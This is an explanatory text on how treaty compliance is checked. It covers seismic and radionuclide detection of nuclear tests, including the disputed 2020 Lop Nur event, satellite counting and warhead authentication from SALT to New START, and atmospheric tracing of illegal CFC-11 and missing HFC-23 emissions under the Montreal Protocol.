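Of the treaty's 321 monitoring stations, 170 are for seismic waves, 60 for infrasound, 11 for underwater sound and 80 for radioactive material. Russia hosts 32 of the network's facilities. It has revoked its ratification of the treaty but still sends their data to Vienna, the treaty organization's head, Robert Floyd, told the newspaper Kommersant (Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*).

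According to CTBTO (2026), the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes and above, which would have a magnitude of about 4.2 in hard rock. Sensitivity varies by region. Around Lop Nur, China's test site, Kitov estimates that the bulletin is complete only above about magnitude 4, or 250 tons by the same formula. Seismologists can often find smaller events by searching for signals that resemble a known earlier one, which Kitov says can lower the threshold about tenfold. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at an American weapons laboratory, who thought that recordings from known test sites might reveal new explosions of a few tons or less.

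The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The first took place when the network was still far from complete, and had a magnitude of about 4.1 and a yield of probably less than a kiloton. The last had a magnitude of about 6.1, which is roughly 160 kilotons by the hard-rock formula. Outside estimates for that test range from about 100 to more than 250 kilotons, partly because outsiders have no test of known yield there to calibrate against.

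Radioactive evidence was scarcer. A station in Canada detected xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, and one in Japan detected it 55 days after the 2013 test. The network could not clearly link xenon to any of the other four tests. Its seismic record is excellent, but North Korea announced its tests and made no known attempt to muffle them, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a state tried to hide.

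### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

American officials had raised suspicions of Russian and Chinese testing since 2019. On October 30, 2025, President Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling to hide its tests. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing.

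On February 17, a second official, Christopher Yeaw, claimed that a station in Kazakhstan, part of the international network, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nur, 720 kilometers away (Landay, 2026, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). He said the data did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast.

The test-ban organization had said on February 6 that it detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day in question. After Yeaw's speech, it added that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at the time he referred to. These statements are compatible because the organization's bulletin lists a weak signal as an event only if three stations record it. The organization said both events were far below 500 tonnes and that it could not determine their cause from these data alone. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion, but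 the organization's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart, though such weak signals can be located only roughly.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a signal from the region of Lop Nur at the same time. The signal's P-waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, pointed out that the signal was weak and recorded at only one station, and said that a natural event remained possible (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

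If the event was a nuclear test, the estimate of its yield depends on how well China muffled it. Dando thought that magnitude 2.75 would mean perhaps tens of tons without a cavity. The hard-rock formula gives only 5 tons, but it is unreliable at such low yields. With a cavity, he thought the true yield could be hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. The estimate also depends on the geology. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's known tests there took place in granite and other rock. If the apparent yield was 10 tons, the true yield could be 200 to 400 tons with a cavity in such rock, compared with 700 tons in salt.

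Tests of this size can still be useful. Liang reports that, according to the National Academies, explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its warhead designs.

Researchers looked for other evidence. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change, but the site is large and the test could have taken place elsewhere. Kitov again searched the network's data for June 21 to 23, using known events as templates, and found 30 possible events in a wide area around the site. Twenty occurred within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested to Kitov that most came from mining and other industry. Analysts had not reviewed any of the 30, and Kitov did not identify any of them as the alleged test.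 The strongest event in the area on the day of the alleged test, about magnitude 4, came 80 minutes after the signal in Yeaw's claim and some 200 kilometers from the test site, so it is unlikely to be related.

The public data are therefore consistent with either a small muffled (decoupled) test or an earthquake. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had other intelligence. On September 30, 2026, American scientists set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting decoupled tests, according to Singh (2026), in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*.

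Inspectors at the site might learn more than analysts can from distant seismometers. They could record aftershocks, look for disturbed ground and sample the soil for argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when an explosion's neutrons strike calcium in the rock. In November 2026 about 250 experts rehearsed such an inspection in the Namibian desert. It was the organization's third large exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The organization cannot send inspectors to Lop Nur until the treaty enters into force.

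## Counting missiles and authenticating warheads

American and Soviet satellites began photographing each other's missile bases in the early 1960s, and by the end of the decade each government could count most of the other's missiles. But no treaty has let inspectors into storage bunkers to count warheads.

### What satellites can count

A missile silo is hard to build in secret. The hole for an American Minuteman missile is about 24 meters deep and nearly 8 meters wide. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) estimates that digging one leaves about 1,100 cubic meters of earth on the surface. The work also takes special machinery, which stands out because silos are usually built in empty country. Within two months in 2021, several teams of private analysts reported hundreds of new silos in northern China.

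Missile submarines are easy to see in port, and shipyards build them in a few halls whose locations are widely known. Each class has a set number of launch tubes, so counting the submarines also gives the number of tubes. Bombers park at a few air bases. The hardest launchers to count are the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, because they leave their garages to go on patrol.

It is harder to tell from orbit whether a silo holds a missile. By one American estimate, loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours and requires cranes and heavy vehicles. Satellites that pass overhead more than once every 12 hours have a good chance of seeing the loading.

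Warheads are much harder for analysts to spot. On a missile, they sit under a nose cone that looks the same whether it covers one warhead or eight. In storage, they are kept in bunkers and can be moved in closed trucks. Short-range weapons are even harder to track, because the same aircraft carry nuclear and conventional bombs. Perkovich's *No Losers* gives this as one reason attempts to limit weapons with ranges under 500 kilometers failed. Outsiders know so little about how many non-strategic warheads Russia has that the estimates Morić and Korda cite range from 1,000 to 2,000.

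### From SALT to New START

The 1972 limit on launchers came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The two governments checked compliance with their own satellites and other sensors, and each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide forces from them. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, notes that the governments never specified which activities would break this promise.

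A second treaty, SALT II, followed in 1979 and also restricted changes to the missiles themselves, which a photograph may not show. Analysts could detect these changes from telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. The treaty banned hiding telemetry when that would impede verification, but let the country conducting the test decide which data the other side needed. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both governments observed it until 1986.

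Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, each government gave the other a detailed database of its missiles, launchers and bombers. Inspectors could arrive at short notice and compare the entries with what they found. Both sides also agreed to share nearly all the telemetry from their missile tests. Analysts could work out how many warheads a missile might carry by counting how often it released a mock warhead, or simulated a release, during a test. Negotiators relied on such evidence when they set the number of warheads assigned to each type of missile.

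Mobile missiles particularly worried the United States because it did not know how many the Soviet Union had already built. START required each missile to be tracked throughout its life. Inspectors outside the assembly plant counted it as it left, a practice that began under the INF Treaty of 1987, and its serial number went into the database. The owner had to give 24 hours' notice before moving it to another base. After an exercise, inspectors could check that the missiles returning to a base were the ones that belonged there. A government could still hide a missile, but it risked discovery whenever it brought the missile to a declared base for repairs or deployment.

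The next treaty, the 2002 Moscow Treaty, had none of this. It capped deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 but did not define which warheads counted, so each side declared a number by its own definition. Woolf concludes that neither could confirm the other's figure, even though START inspections were still taking place.

New START, signed in 2010, restored the definitions but had simpler checks than START. The negotiators dropped inspectors at the factory gate and notices of exercises, but extended serial numbers to every missile and bomber under the treaty. Critics objected that Russia would supply its own serial numbers, so the United States could not be sure that each was unique. American negotiators answered that inspectors could check the numbers at the bases. After 15 years of START, the United States also knew far more about Russia's missiles than it had in 1991.

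| Agreement | Main limit | Information each side supplied | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Silos and submarine launch tubes | None | None |
| SALT II (1979) | Launchers and bombers | A simple database, some telemetry | None |
| START (1991) | Launchers, bombers and assigned warheads | A detailed database, notifications, nearly all telemetry | Many types, plus permanent posts at missile plants |
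| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 2,200 deployed warheads, without a definition | None | None |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers in all | A detailed database, notifications, telemetry from up to five launches a year | Up to 18 a year |

During a New START visit to a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile. The host then showed them the missile's re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, under a cover. The inspectors counted the bumps in the cover and compared the total with the declared number. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Morić and Korda report that Russian inspectors objected to the hard covers on American Trident missiles because they suspected that a Trident could carry more than the eight warheads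 it was supposed to.

Random selection made these visits more useful than their small number suggests. Suppose a country has 300 missiles, 30 of which carry more warheads than declared, and inspectors open ten at random each year. The chance that none of the ten is overloaded is about 0.9^10, or 35 percent, so the inspectors have about a 65 percent chance of finding a violation in the first year and an 88 percent chance within two years. A country that overloaded only three missiles would have about a 90 percent chance of escaping detection in the first year, but would gain very little.

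### Counted and actual warheads

Inspectors could check the declared number of warheads on a missile, but bombers required a different rule. In peacetime, bombers' nuclear weapons are stored nearby rather than mounted, so a count of mounted warheads would have been zero. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

The effect is large. The American plan for meeting the treaty had 400 land-based missiles, 240 submarine missiles and 60 bombers, which adds up to the limit of 700. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each land-based missile carries one warhead, each submarine missile carries four or five on average, and up to 800 weapons are available for the bombers. With an average of 4.5 for the submarine missiles, the totals are:

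| Weapons | Treaty count | Mounted in peacetime | Mounted, plus stored bomber weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 240 submarine missiles | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| 60 bombers | 60 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 1,540 | 1,480 | 2,280 |

The United States could therefore meet the limit of 1,550 with about 2,300 warheads on its missiles or available to its bombers. Both governments knew this when they signed. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and can be recalled, so negotiators worried less about them than about missiles. The rule was also easy to verify, since inspectors only had to count aircraft.

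### The radiation from a warhead

A treaty that covered stored warheads would need a way to confirm that an object is a warhead and not an empty casing. The obvious evidence is radiation. Plutonium and uranium constantly give off gamma rays, and plutonium also gives off many neutrons, which pass through most casings. But the neutrons spread out as they travel. If a warhead emits *S* neutrons a second, the number crossing each square meter at a distance *r* is

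*S* / (4π*r*²)

A warhead with 4 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium emits roughly 240,000 neutrons a second. At 10 meters, about 190 cross each square meter every second, which is close to the natural background from cosmic rays. At 500 kilometers, a typical height for a satellite, one would cross each square meter every five months, even if the air absorbed none.

In July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested detectors on a real warhead aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. An American gamma-ray detector placed on the launch tube of a cruise missile identified both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The Americans estimated that it could have done so from about 4 meters away. A neutron detector on a Soviet helicopter detected the warhead from tens of meters away. At these ranges, inspectors can use radiation to check a nearby object but not to search a country.

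A good measurement also reveals too much about the warhead's design. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a precise detector can be used to determine the composition of the plutonium. Low-energy rays escape only from near the surface of the metal, while high-energy rays come from deeper inside, so a physicist can compare the two to estimate the thickness of the layers. The neutron count helps to show how much plutonium there is. A rival could use such data to look for weaknesses in the warhead, and a country without nuclear weapons could use them to design one. A cruder measurement reveals less, but it makes it easier for a cheat to pass off something else as a warhead, perhaps a lump of plutonium in a box.

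### Templates and information barriers

Inspectors can check a warhead without knowing what it should look like by comparing it with a reference warhead, or template, that they trust. The usual proposal is to pick the template at random from a deployed missile, because a country that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own defenses. Inspectors measure the template and then each warhead that the host presents for dismantling. If the results match, the warhead is of the same type as the template. The measurements still contain the host's secrets, however, so the inspectors can't be allowed to read them.

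An information barrier does this by placing a sealed computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer analyzes the data and turns on a green light for yes or a red light for no. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, using a real plutonium component from a weapon. The visitors saw the lights but not the data. The system checked six general properties instead of using a template. These included whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, whether there was more than a set amount and whether it was symmetrical.

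Britain and Norway tried the idea in a full inspection exercise in 2009. Norway has no nuclear weapons and has promised not to acquire any, so the British could not show its inspectors a real warhead. So the teams swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed country and Britons the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt used in place of plutonium.

Both sides have to trust the box. The host could build in a hidden switch that turns on the green light for a fake warhead, and the inspectors could build in a hidden memory that records secrets. One remedy is to make several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The box they use on a warhead has to stay behind because it may have stored secret data, so the inspectors have to assume it was the same as the ones they took apart.

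### Zero-knowledge tests

A more recent approach avoids recording the secret at all. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, a computer science method for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have also proposed using these proofs for verifying AI training.

In the version that Princeton researchers developed, neutrons pass through the warhead into a grid of detectors behind it. Normally the pattern would be a kind of X-ray picture. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the negative of that picture:

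final count = (*N* − *t*) + *t*′

Here *N* is an agreed total, *t* is the number of neutrons the template would let through to that detector, and *t*′ is the number the tested object lets through. If the two objects match, every detector ends at about *N* and the picture is blank. For example, if *N* is 1,200 and the template lets through 400, the host loads 800. A genuine warhead then brings the count to 1,200, while a fake that lets through 500 brings it to 1,300.

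The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors with the negative of the fake. In the safeguard that *ZKPs* (2020) describes, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the tested object. If the host has loaded one set to match a fake, that set has a 50 percent chance of ending up behind the template and exposing the fraud. After ten rounds, a cheating host's chance of escaping detection is about 1 in 1,000.

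*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested the method with steel and aluminum cubes. The detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them. They have no electronics for either side to tamper with. Matching objects gave the blank result, apart from random noise.

That noise limits what the test can detect. With 1,200 bubbles, the highest number in the experiment, the count varies by about 35, the square root of 1,200. The fake in the example above, with 100 extra bubbles, would probably stand out, but a subtler one with 20 extra in a single detector would not. Higher counts would help. The researchers had not yet tried the method on nuclear material.

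Another group uses slower neutrons, which can distinguish isotopes better. Each isotope absorbs neutrons most strongly at particular energies, so the energies missing from the beam show which isotopes it passed through. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulated such a test on a hollow sphere of nuclear material and found that the test could compare the sphere with a template without revealing the sphere's shape or composition.

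*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) followed with an experiment that used molybdenum and tungsten in place of uranium and plutonium. The researchers put a filter in the beam with the object, so the detector measured only their combined absorption. If the total is 10 units, the object might account for 3 and the filter for 7, or the other way around. An inspector who does not know what is in the filter learns only that the object accounts for no more than 10. The filter stays the same for the template and the tested object, so any difference between the two measurements must come from the object. The researchers measured from three angles, because two different shapes can look alike from one direction, and compared the results statistically. The experiment showed that the method could work, but it used only simple objects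 and a simple filter.

Real warheads may be harder to compare. Two of the same type can differ slightly because of their age or manufacture, and the 2017 study recommends research on how much this matters. Small differences could make a genuine warhead fail the test. In the Princeton method they could also leak secrets, because the picture is blank only when the objects match and otherwise shows where they differ.

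Even a perfect test would confirm only the warheads that the host presents, not whether others remained in an undeclared bunker.

### After New START

Much of New START's monitoring ended before the treaty did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then stopped sending its own. The treaty's legal limits ended when it expired in February 2026. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* describes how the two countries also lost their promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and a joint commission for settling disputes. They still notify each other of missile launches under an older agreement.

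The years without inspections give some idea of what satellites and other intelligence can do alone. In January 2025, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits. It also said that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Morić and Korda take the first finding as evidence that remote monitoring can detect a large violation. That is plausible for launchers, but as far as anyone knows there was no large violation to detect. The second finding suggests that American intelligence could not determine whether Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit.

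An American submarine-launched missile that now carries four or five warheads can hold eight, so 240 missiles could carry 1,920 warheads instead of about 1,080. A Russian satellite might detect cranes at the pier, but crews also use them for maintenance, so the images would not prove that warheads were being added. Under New START, Russian inspectors could have asked to look inside a missile. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States would more realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, which would take many months. The United States could arm its bombers within days or weeks. Russia could add perhaps 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines.

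Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START talks, told CFR that without inspections the ranges in intelligence estimates will widen, and commanders will then probably "ask for more stuff." Losing the promise about satellites could also be dangerous in a crisis. If a satellite that watches for missile launches suddenly failed, analysts might suspect an attack had begun.

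Morić and Korda propose to recover some of the lost information without inspectors. Each side would choose a few of the other's silos and name a time, and the owner would open the doors as a satellite passed. The owner could also take the nose cone off a missile so that the other side could count its re-entry vehicles in the satellite images. The images could not distinguish warheads from decoys, but the count would set an upper limit on the missile's warheads. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes large enough to read from orbit. The plan avoids foreign visitors, to whom Russia objects, but both governments would still have to agree to display their weapons.

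They have made no such agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), Trump declined Putin's offer to keep the New START limits for another year and called for talks that include China. But according to the association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi's statement before the Shenzhen summit in November left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts.

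## Checking reported production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals

Under the Montreal Protocol, a secretariat in Nairobi compares the production and trade figures that governments send in, and scientists who measure the air can sometimes show that those figures are wrong. The protocol has no international inspectorate and no equivalent of the visits that let Americans and Russians look inside each other's missiles. No foreign official has a right to enter a chemical plant to see what it makes.

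### Annual reports

Companies supply the original figures. American law, for example, requires every company that produces, imports or exports a controlled chemical to report the amounts, according to the EPA, the country's environmental regulator. Article 7 of the treaty then requires each government to tell the secretariat how much of each chemical the country produced, imported, exported, destroyed and used as feedstock. The secretariat uses these national totals to work out the country's calculated consumption and compares it with the country's limit.

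According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), all 198 parties have sent figures for 2023 and all but Armenia have sent them for 2024, but only 170 met the 2024 reporting deadline, which was nine months after the end of that year. The secretariat may therefore not learn of a violation that begins in January until 21 months later, even if the government reports it honestly.

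The reports often contain mistakes. The secretariat listed eight countries whose consumption for 2024 seemed to exceed a limit. Five then corrected their figures, which put them within their limits. Mozambique, for instance, cut its total for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) from 1,184,182 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent to 652,110, just below its limit of 655,255. HFCs are coolants that replaced the ozone-depleting ones. They do not harm the ozone layer, but the parties added them to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment because HFCs strongly warm the climate.

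Such corrections may well be honest. Belize asked to change an old figure from 1,137,903 tons to 112,035, which looks like a typing error. But the secretariat can only ask for more documents, and can't send anyone to count the cylinders in a warehouse.

### Licenses and matching

Imports and exports are easier to check than production because two governments have a record of each legal shipment. A 1997 amendment to the treaty requires every government to license imports and exports, so that customs officers can stop unlicensed shipments.

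The secretariat also compares exporters' figures with importers' figures. Suppose one country reports exporting 100 tons of a coolant to another, which reports importing only 60. Smugglers may have taken the other 40 tons, but that cargo may also have left in December and arrived in January, or the importing country may have recorded it as a different chemical. The secretariat sends each importing country the total that other countries say they shipped there, and the governments involved can look for the reason for any difference.

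In 2024, exporting countries named the destination for 99 percent of their exports by weight, but importing countries named the source for only 72 percent of their imports, because naming the source is voluntary. The secretariat offered the import data to 71 exporting countries, and 25 asked for it.

The world totals do not match either. For 2019, governments reported 429,575 tons of imports but only 238,935 tons of exports, probably in large part because many importers had begun to report HFCs before China, the largest exporter, did. By 2024, reported exports were about 6 percent higher than imports, or about 36,000 tons. A difference that large could conceal a great deal of smuggling, but it does not show that any took place.

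The treaty also bans trade with states that have not joined in CFCs and most other ozone-depleting chemicals, and a country that exports to a non-party cannot subtract the shipment from its own consumption. This gave states that needed the chemicals a strong reason to join, and every state has now joined. Similar rules for HFCs, under the Kigali Amendment, start in 2033. In November 2026, 22 of the 198 parties had not ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

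### When a country exceeds its limit

The Implementation Committee, made up of ten governments, deals with countries that break a limit or fail to report. It asks the country for an explanation and may gather information there, but only if that country's government invites it. The committee then makes recommendations to the yearly meeting of all parties. Usually the country agrees to a timetable for getting back under its limit, often with money and advice.

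The parties can also suspend a country's rights under the treaty, but they had never stopped a member's trade until November 2025. That month, they barred all trade with North Korea in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a weaker class of ozone-depleting coolants, according to *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers United Nations talks. At the November meeting, the parties also failed to agree on the committee's members because of a dispute over one seat, which they didn't settle until July 2026.

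The closest thing to inspections under the treaty is the auditing of work it funds. Richer countries finance a Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, which helps developing countries give up the chemicals. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to end its CFC production over about ten years. It paid in yearly installments, and each payment depended on an audit. Auditors visited the plants and compared production records with purchases of raw materials, stocks and sales. Owners of closed plants had to dismantle the main equipment so they could not restart it.

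China admitted the auditors because it wanted the money. They were well placed to notice if a plant on their list kept running, but they had no way to find one built in secret.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

Industrialized countries ended most CFC production by January 1996, but developing countries could continue until 2010, and Russia kept producing in breach of its obligations. CFCs therefore remained cheap and plentiful on the world market just as they became scarce in the United States, where millions of car air conditioners still used CFC-12. A US tax, which had passed $5 a pound by 1995, raised the price of legal CFCs further. Smugglers who avoided the tax could undercut legal sellers and still make a large profit. Officials in Miami ranked CFCs as the second most profitable contraband, after cocaine.

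Many smugglers used false papers. Some declared that their CFCs were bound for Latin America and then sold them in the United States. Others labeled new CFCs as recycled. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* does not count recycled material as production. A laboratory can hardly tell well-cleaned old CFCs from new ones.

American chemical companies were among the first to notice the smuggling. They had expected a shortage to raise prices and sales of their remaining stocks, but both were lower than they had forecast. Customs officers, tax investigators and the EPA then compared shipping papers with import permits and tax payments, and followed suspicious cargoes to their buyers. Estimates of the amount smuggled into the country in the mid-1990s ranged from about 10,000 to 20,000 tons a year.

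Governments learned of the smuggling from prices, seizures and tax records, while the treaty's own reports showed little sign of it. In response, the parties adopted the licensing rules of 1997. Russia used foreign money to close its CFC plants at the end of 2000, which removed one of the smugglers' main sources.

### The CFC-11 case

Licenses and trade figures cannot reveal a chemical that a company secretly makes and sells within one country. This happened in China in the 2010s with CFC-11, which manufacturers had long used in insulating foam.

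Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, and the worldwide ban took effect in 2010. Old foam still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have declined. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues at NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, and partner institutions measured the gas at remote stations around the world. In May 2018, their paper *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it had before 2012.

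Scientists can calculate global emissions from such measurements with a simple balance:

emissions = amount removed by nature − fall in the total amount in the air

Montzka told the Associated Press (2018) that sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the air each year. If the air holds about 5.4 million tons, sunlight destroys about 108,000 tons a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tons in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 58,000.

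Using this method, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen since 2012 by about 25 percent, or 13,000 tons a year, give or take 5,000 tons. The result is sensitive to the removal rate. In the example above, a rate of 1.9 percent would reduce the estimated emissions by 5,400 tons, about two-fifths of the reported rise. A change in the winds that carry the gas upward could have had such an effect. The researchers tested this with a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere and confirmed that emissions had increased, but found that the increase could be as little as half their first estimate.

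Other evidence suggested new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by about half, as it would if someone in the north had started to release more. In Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 had begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases. The researchers did not think old foam could account for the increase and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

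Within weeks, the *New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, went to foam makers in China and found some that used CFC-11. The group reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using the chemical, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. This was direct evidence of a violation, but nobody could tell from a few conversations how much of the global rise these companies accounted for.

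### Tracing the gas to a region

To answer that, scientists needed stations closer to the source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from two, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. These stations measure CFC-11 in the air many times a day. The readings stay near a steady background level in clean ocean air and rise for a few hours or days when the wind has crossed a source. These spikes had grown since 2012.

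A weather model can show where the air in each spike has been. It also gives the station's sensitivity to each region, which is how much the reading would rise for a given amount of emissions there. This depends on how long the air spent near the ground in the region and how much it mixed with cleaner air on the way:

rise above background = sum over all regions (emissions × sensitivity)

The simplified example below has three regions and gives sensitivities in parts per trillion for every 1,000 tons emitted a year.

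| Day | Sensitivity to region A | Sensitivity to region B | Sensitivity to region C | Measured rise (parts per trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Thursday | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.3 |

The readings from both days fit only if region A emits 7,000 tons a year and region B emits 2,000. But no air from region C reached the station, so the readings would be the same whether C emitted nothing or 50,000 tons a year. Emissions from regions without nearby stations go undetected for the same reason until they mix into the global total, and by then nobody can tell where they came from.

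In practice, scientists use thousands of readings and divide the map into many more regions. They start with a rough estimate of each region's emissions and adjust it until the model fits the measurements. Where the measurements contain little information, the final estimate stays close to the initial one. Errors in the modeled winds can also lead scientists to attribute emissions to the wrong place.

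Rigby and colleagues found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tons a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts this at 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and reports that stations outside Asia detected signs of falling emissions in their regions. The rest of the increase could have come from other parts of China or from any country the stations could not observe.

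The study could not measure the secret production, which was probably several times larger than the extra emissions because foam holds most of its gas for years. The measurements also could not identify the industry responsible, as the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* points out, so investigators had to visit companies to find out.

### The response and the later fall

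China's government inspected foam companies, closed some illegal CFC plants and began to expand its own monitoring. The parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and the World Meteorological Organization published the scientists' findings in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021).

Emissions then dropped quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) used the same two stations and estimated 5,000 tons for 2019, below the 2008–2012 average of about 7,200. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019. The timing suggests the publicity and the crackdown worked, though the measurements alone cannot show why producers stopped.

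The 2018 paper came out more than five years after the increase began, and locating a large part of the source took another year. According to a NOAA summary, the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment identified the source region for at least half of the unexpected emissions. But leaks from old foam are too uncertain, and the gaps between stations too wide, for scientists to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have ended. The assessment also lists unexplained emissions of several other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11.

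### Legal production

Governments reported making about 179,000 tons of CFCs in 2024, almost all of it for use as feedstock, which is exempt. Finding a working CFC plant would therefore not be enough to prove a violation. An investigator would need the plant's records to show that some of its CFCs went to other uses.

More feedstock also seems to escape than experts once assumed. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann and colleagues (2026) used air measurements as well as reported production. They projected that 3.6 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals made for feedstock would escape between 2024 and 2100, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Earlier estimates assumed 0.5 percent. Countries used about 2.2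 million tons of controlled chemicals as feedstock in 2024, so a 3.6 percent rate would mean losing nearly 80,000 tons a year, compared with 11,000 at 0.5 percent. The leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by 6 to 11 years even if every country stays within its limits.

### The missing HFC-23

One of the largest feedstocks is HCFC-22, which chemical companies turn into nonstick plastics such as Teflon. Making HCFC-22 also creates a small amount of HFC-23 as a byproduct. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks, describes HFC-23 as the longest-lived and most potent greenhouse gas among the HFCs. The Kigali Amendment requires factories to destroy it as far as practicable. They can burn it, but this costs money and earns them nothing.

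HFC-23 emissions measured in the air are far higher than those that governments report or experts can estimate from factory data. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) puts the gap at 9,600 to 13,300 tons a year. The treaty treats HFC-23 as having 14,800 times the warming potential of carbon dioxide, so the gap is equivalent to 142 to 197 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

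The measured total for HFC-23 emissions is harder to dispute than the one for CFC-11. HFC-23 stays in the air for more than 200 years, so natural processes remove less than half a percent of it each year, and an error in the removal rate makes little difference. The gap between measured and reported emissions must therefore come mainly from factories that destroy less HFC-23 than they report, or from sources nobody has counted.

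The treaty's technical panel has looked for such sources without success. Some newer coolants produce a little HFC-23 as they break down in the air, but EFCTC, a European industry group, estimates that this came to less than 17 tons in 2022. The group has an interest in a low figure, but even a hundred times as much would leave most of the gap unexplained. The panel also noted that a market that paid factories to destroy HFC-23 ended in 2015, around the time the gap opened. Losing this income would have given factories a reason to stop destroying the gas, but the panel called any link speculative.

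The parties have mostly responded by asking for better data. In 2024 they revised the reporting forms for HFC-23. In November 2025 some delegates asked why they should keep ordering the same studies, while others replied that the gap was too large to be explained by uncertainty. The parties agreed on further analysis. *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the EIA, which had investigated the foam makers, says emissions have fallen but the remaining gap still raises doubts about compliance. The issue came up again at the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

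### Monitoring in 2026

More monitoring stations would help with HFC-23 and any future case like CFC-11. NRDC, an American environmental group, notes that several regions have none. Scientists found the source of the CFC-11 partly because it happened to be upwind of stations in Korea and Japan. If the same plants had been in a region without stations, they would have slowed the global decline in CFC-11 just as much, but investigators would have had to rely on informants and undercover visits to find them.

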